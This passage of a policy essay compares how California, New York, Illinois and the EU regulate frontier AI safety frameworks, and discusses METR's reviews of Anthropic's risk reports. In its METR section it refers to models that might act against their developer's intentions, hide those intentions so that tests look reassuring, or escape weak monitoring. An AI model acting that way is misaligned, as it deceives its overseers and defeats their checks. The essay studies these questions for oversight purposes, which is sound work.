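| Who can question a framework | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general, with an auditor's report | The Commission, through its AI Office |
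| Control of changes | Publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | Similar to California | Similar to California | Log of changes and reasons; full text to the AI Office within five business days |
| Outside assessor | Not required | Not required | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Civil penalties | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
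| Benefit of following the framework | Avoids a penalty | Avoids a penalty | Avoids a penalty | Helps show compliance with the AI Act |

For a company with €10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is €300 million. But the Commission would have to prove a violation of the act, because breaking the code is not itself an offense.

Even the EU's rules depend on companies recognizing when a duty applies. LawAI argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act's duty to report serious incidents depends on one definition whose scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public collection of software. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be partly responsible.

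### How detailed should a framework be?

None of these regimes specifies which tests companies should run. John Bailey defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to implement SB 53, published in November, contains a similar idea. It argues that governments that act too early may lock in policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, while the government checks what they say. The approach comes from *The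 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for the state without endorsing any bill.

Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risks. The state's starting point is very permissive, since SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' disclosures, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

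The main objection to more detail is that it goes out of date. An earlier Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) argued that this can happen quickly to laws that single out models by features such as the computing power used to train them, and that a regulator with the power to update such a law may struggle to do so. The paper recommended regulating the large companies that build the models instead. New York took a step in this direction when it began to define its largest developers by revenue rather than computing power.

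Specific tests can become outdated just as quickly. If a law had specified Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge, it would have become almost useless once the company's models passed most of them.

But a framework can specify what a company will do in detail without naming a particular test. For example, a developer could promise to have an outside team test whether every model can help with biological weapons before release, and to record who did the testing, when, and what they found. Even if the team changed its methods every month, an official could still check whether the testing happened, and a release without it would plainly break the promise. The law could require this detail from every developer, so that none would gain by leaving it out.

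### Who would do the checking?

A promise like that helps only if somebody competent reads the records. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies another gap. State laws require developers to report incidents, but not to investigate them in any particular way or keep specific evidence. An official who reads a report 15 days after an AI agent breaks into another company may have only the developer's account. Requiring developers to keep the agent's activity logs would make that account easier to verify without affecting how they build their models.

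The objection that regulators lack expertise is harder to answer. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do and what can go wrong. The same few people move between government, companies and research groups. Of those who worked on the Carnegie study, one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves can bring expertise into government but also make it harder to find an evaluator with no stake in the result.

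Illinois deals with the shortage by relying on private auditors. ARI's plan instead gives the government the main role until a healthy market for private assurance develops. In separate principles, ARI insists that the government approve any private assessors and keep the power to act when they fail. ARI's approach is safer if officials can gain the necessary skills quickly. If they can't, government examinations could become as superficial as the one-day visits that Braithwaite described in the drug industry.

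### What METR could and could not establish

Reviews by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, show how much an expert outsider can learn. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, but METR found it too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

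METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a whole field. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published a risk assessment would have missed that the report's argument was inadequate.

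METR's October review covered a different danger, that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or blacked out any part of the review, but did neither.

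They thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

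A skilled reader with the internal report can therefore tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the public version gives a fair impression. But Jurkovic and colleagues could not discover problems that Anthropic had missed or left out, because they had no other source of information. They also could not establish that the models were safe, because a model that hides its intentions well would produce test results that reassure even a careful reader.

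In November, METR published a review based on much better access, which included the internal report and extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

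The public cannot check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a legitimate concern, especially if the evidence explains how to speed up AI research. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's reputation.

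Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of Anthropic's report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company said the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been accurate, but readers could easily have thought that Anthropic was further from its threshold than it was.

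Confidential access for officials would solve part of this problem. The EU's AI Office can read an unredacted framework, and an Illinois auditor will be able to read unredacted reports, without competitors learning trade secrets. But these readers may not ask METR's questions, particularly in Illinois, where the auditor checks whether a company followed its own rules.

### A rule for changing the rules

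None of the four regimes requires a company to get approval before weakening its framework. American nuclear power plants face a stricter rule when they change their emergency plans for responding to a release of radiation (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.54(q)).

Under the version of the rule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2011, a plant can change its plan without the commission's prior approval only if the new plan still meets the commission's planning standards and the plant has an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness. The plant reports such a change within 30 days of putting it into effect, with a summary of the analysis.

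Suppose a plant's emergency plan requires extra staff to arrive within 60 minutes. The plant could replace its pagers with a phone system that reaches the same people just as fast, as long as it recorded its analysis. It would probably need permission to allow 90 minutes instead. SB 53 lets a developer make either kind of change before explaining it.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is a good test of how such a rule would work for AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended both the change and the company's separate compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. The promise was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document, so the rule could affect this decision only if it covered that policy, as this example assumes.

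Anthropic would first have to decide whether the change reduced the policy's effectiveness. The nuclear rule defines a reduction as a loss of the plant's *capability* to perform an emergency planning function. By that definition, Anthropic could argue that it had lost no capability, since it could still pause and did delay new models nine months later. An AI rule should instead define a reduction by what the company is bound to do. The change removed Anthropic's commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind, so the company would have needed approval.

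The regulator would then have to judge Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, which would mean predicting how several competitors would behave during a pause. The nuclear commission doesn't have to make such predictions, because one plant's sirens work equally well whatever another plant does. The AI regulator would also have to decide whether Anthropic's new risk reports and safety goals made up for the lost promise. Officials might reasonably approve the change on condition that Anthropic kept publishing those reports.

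Smaller changes could be just as hard to classify. Anthropic extended its testing deadline from three months to six, saying that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. A longer gap between tests gives a dangerous ability more time to go undetected, but a rushed test might miss it entirely. The nuclear commission did not define a reduction in effectiveness until 2011, about three decades after it first adopted the rule, and it had far more experience with emergency plans than any government has with AI frameworks.

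The rule could also discourage strict promises. Lawyers writing the first version would see that a company would need permission to retreat from "we will pause" but could delete "we may pause" without weakening anything. Nuclear plant operators cannot start with a vague plan, because the commission sets standards for the plan and reviews it before licensing the plant. An amendment rule for AI would need a similar minimum, like the output floor that limits how far banks can lower their own capital requirements. The EU's measurable tiers could form part of that minimum.

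A legislature could begin with a narrower rule that requires approval only when a company removes a number, a deadline or a named reviewer. Officials could find most such changes by comparing the old and new texts. The rule would have covered DeepMind's deletion of "2x" and of its three named councils, and xAI's change from saying it would notify the police "immediately" to saying "we may notify" them. It would not have covered Anthropic's change to its promise to pause, because that promise contained no number, deadline or named reviewer.
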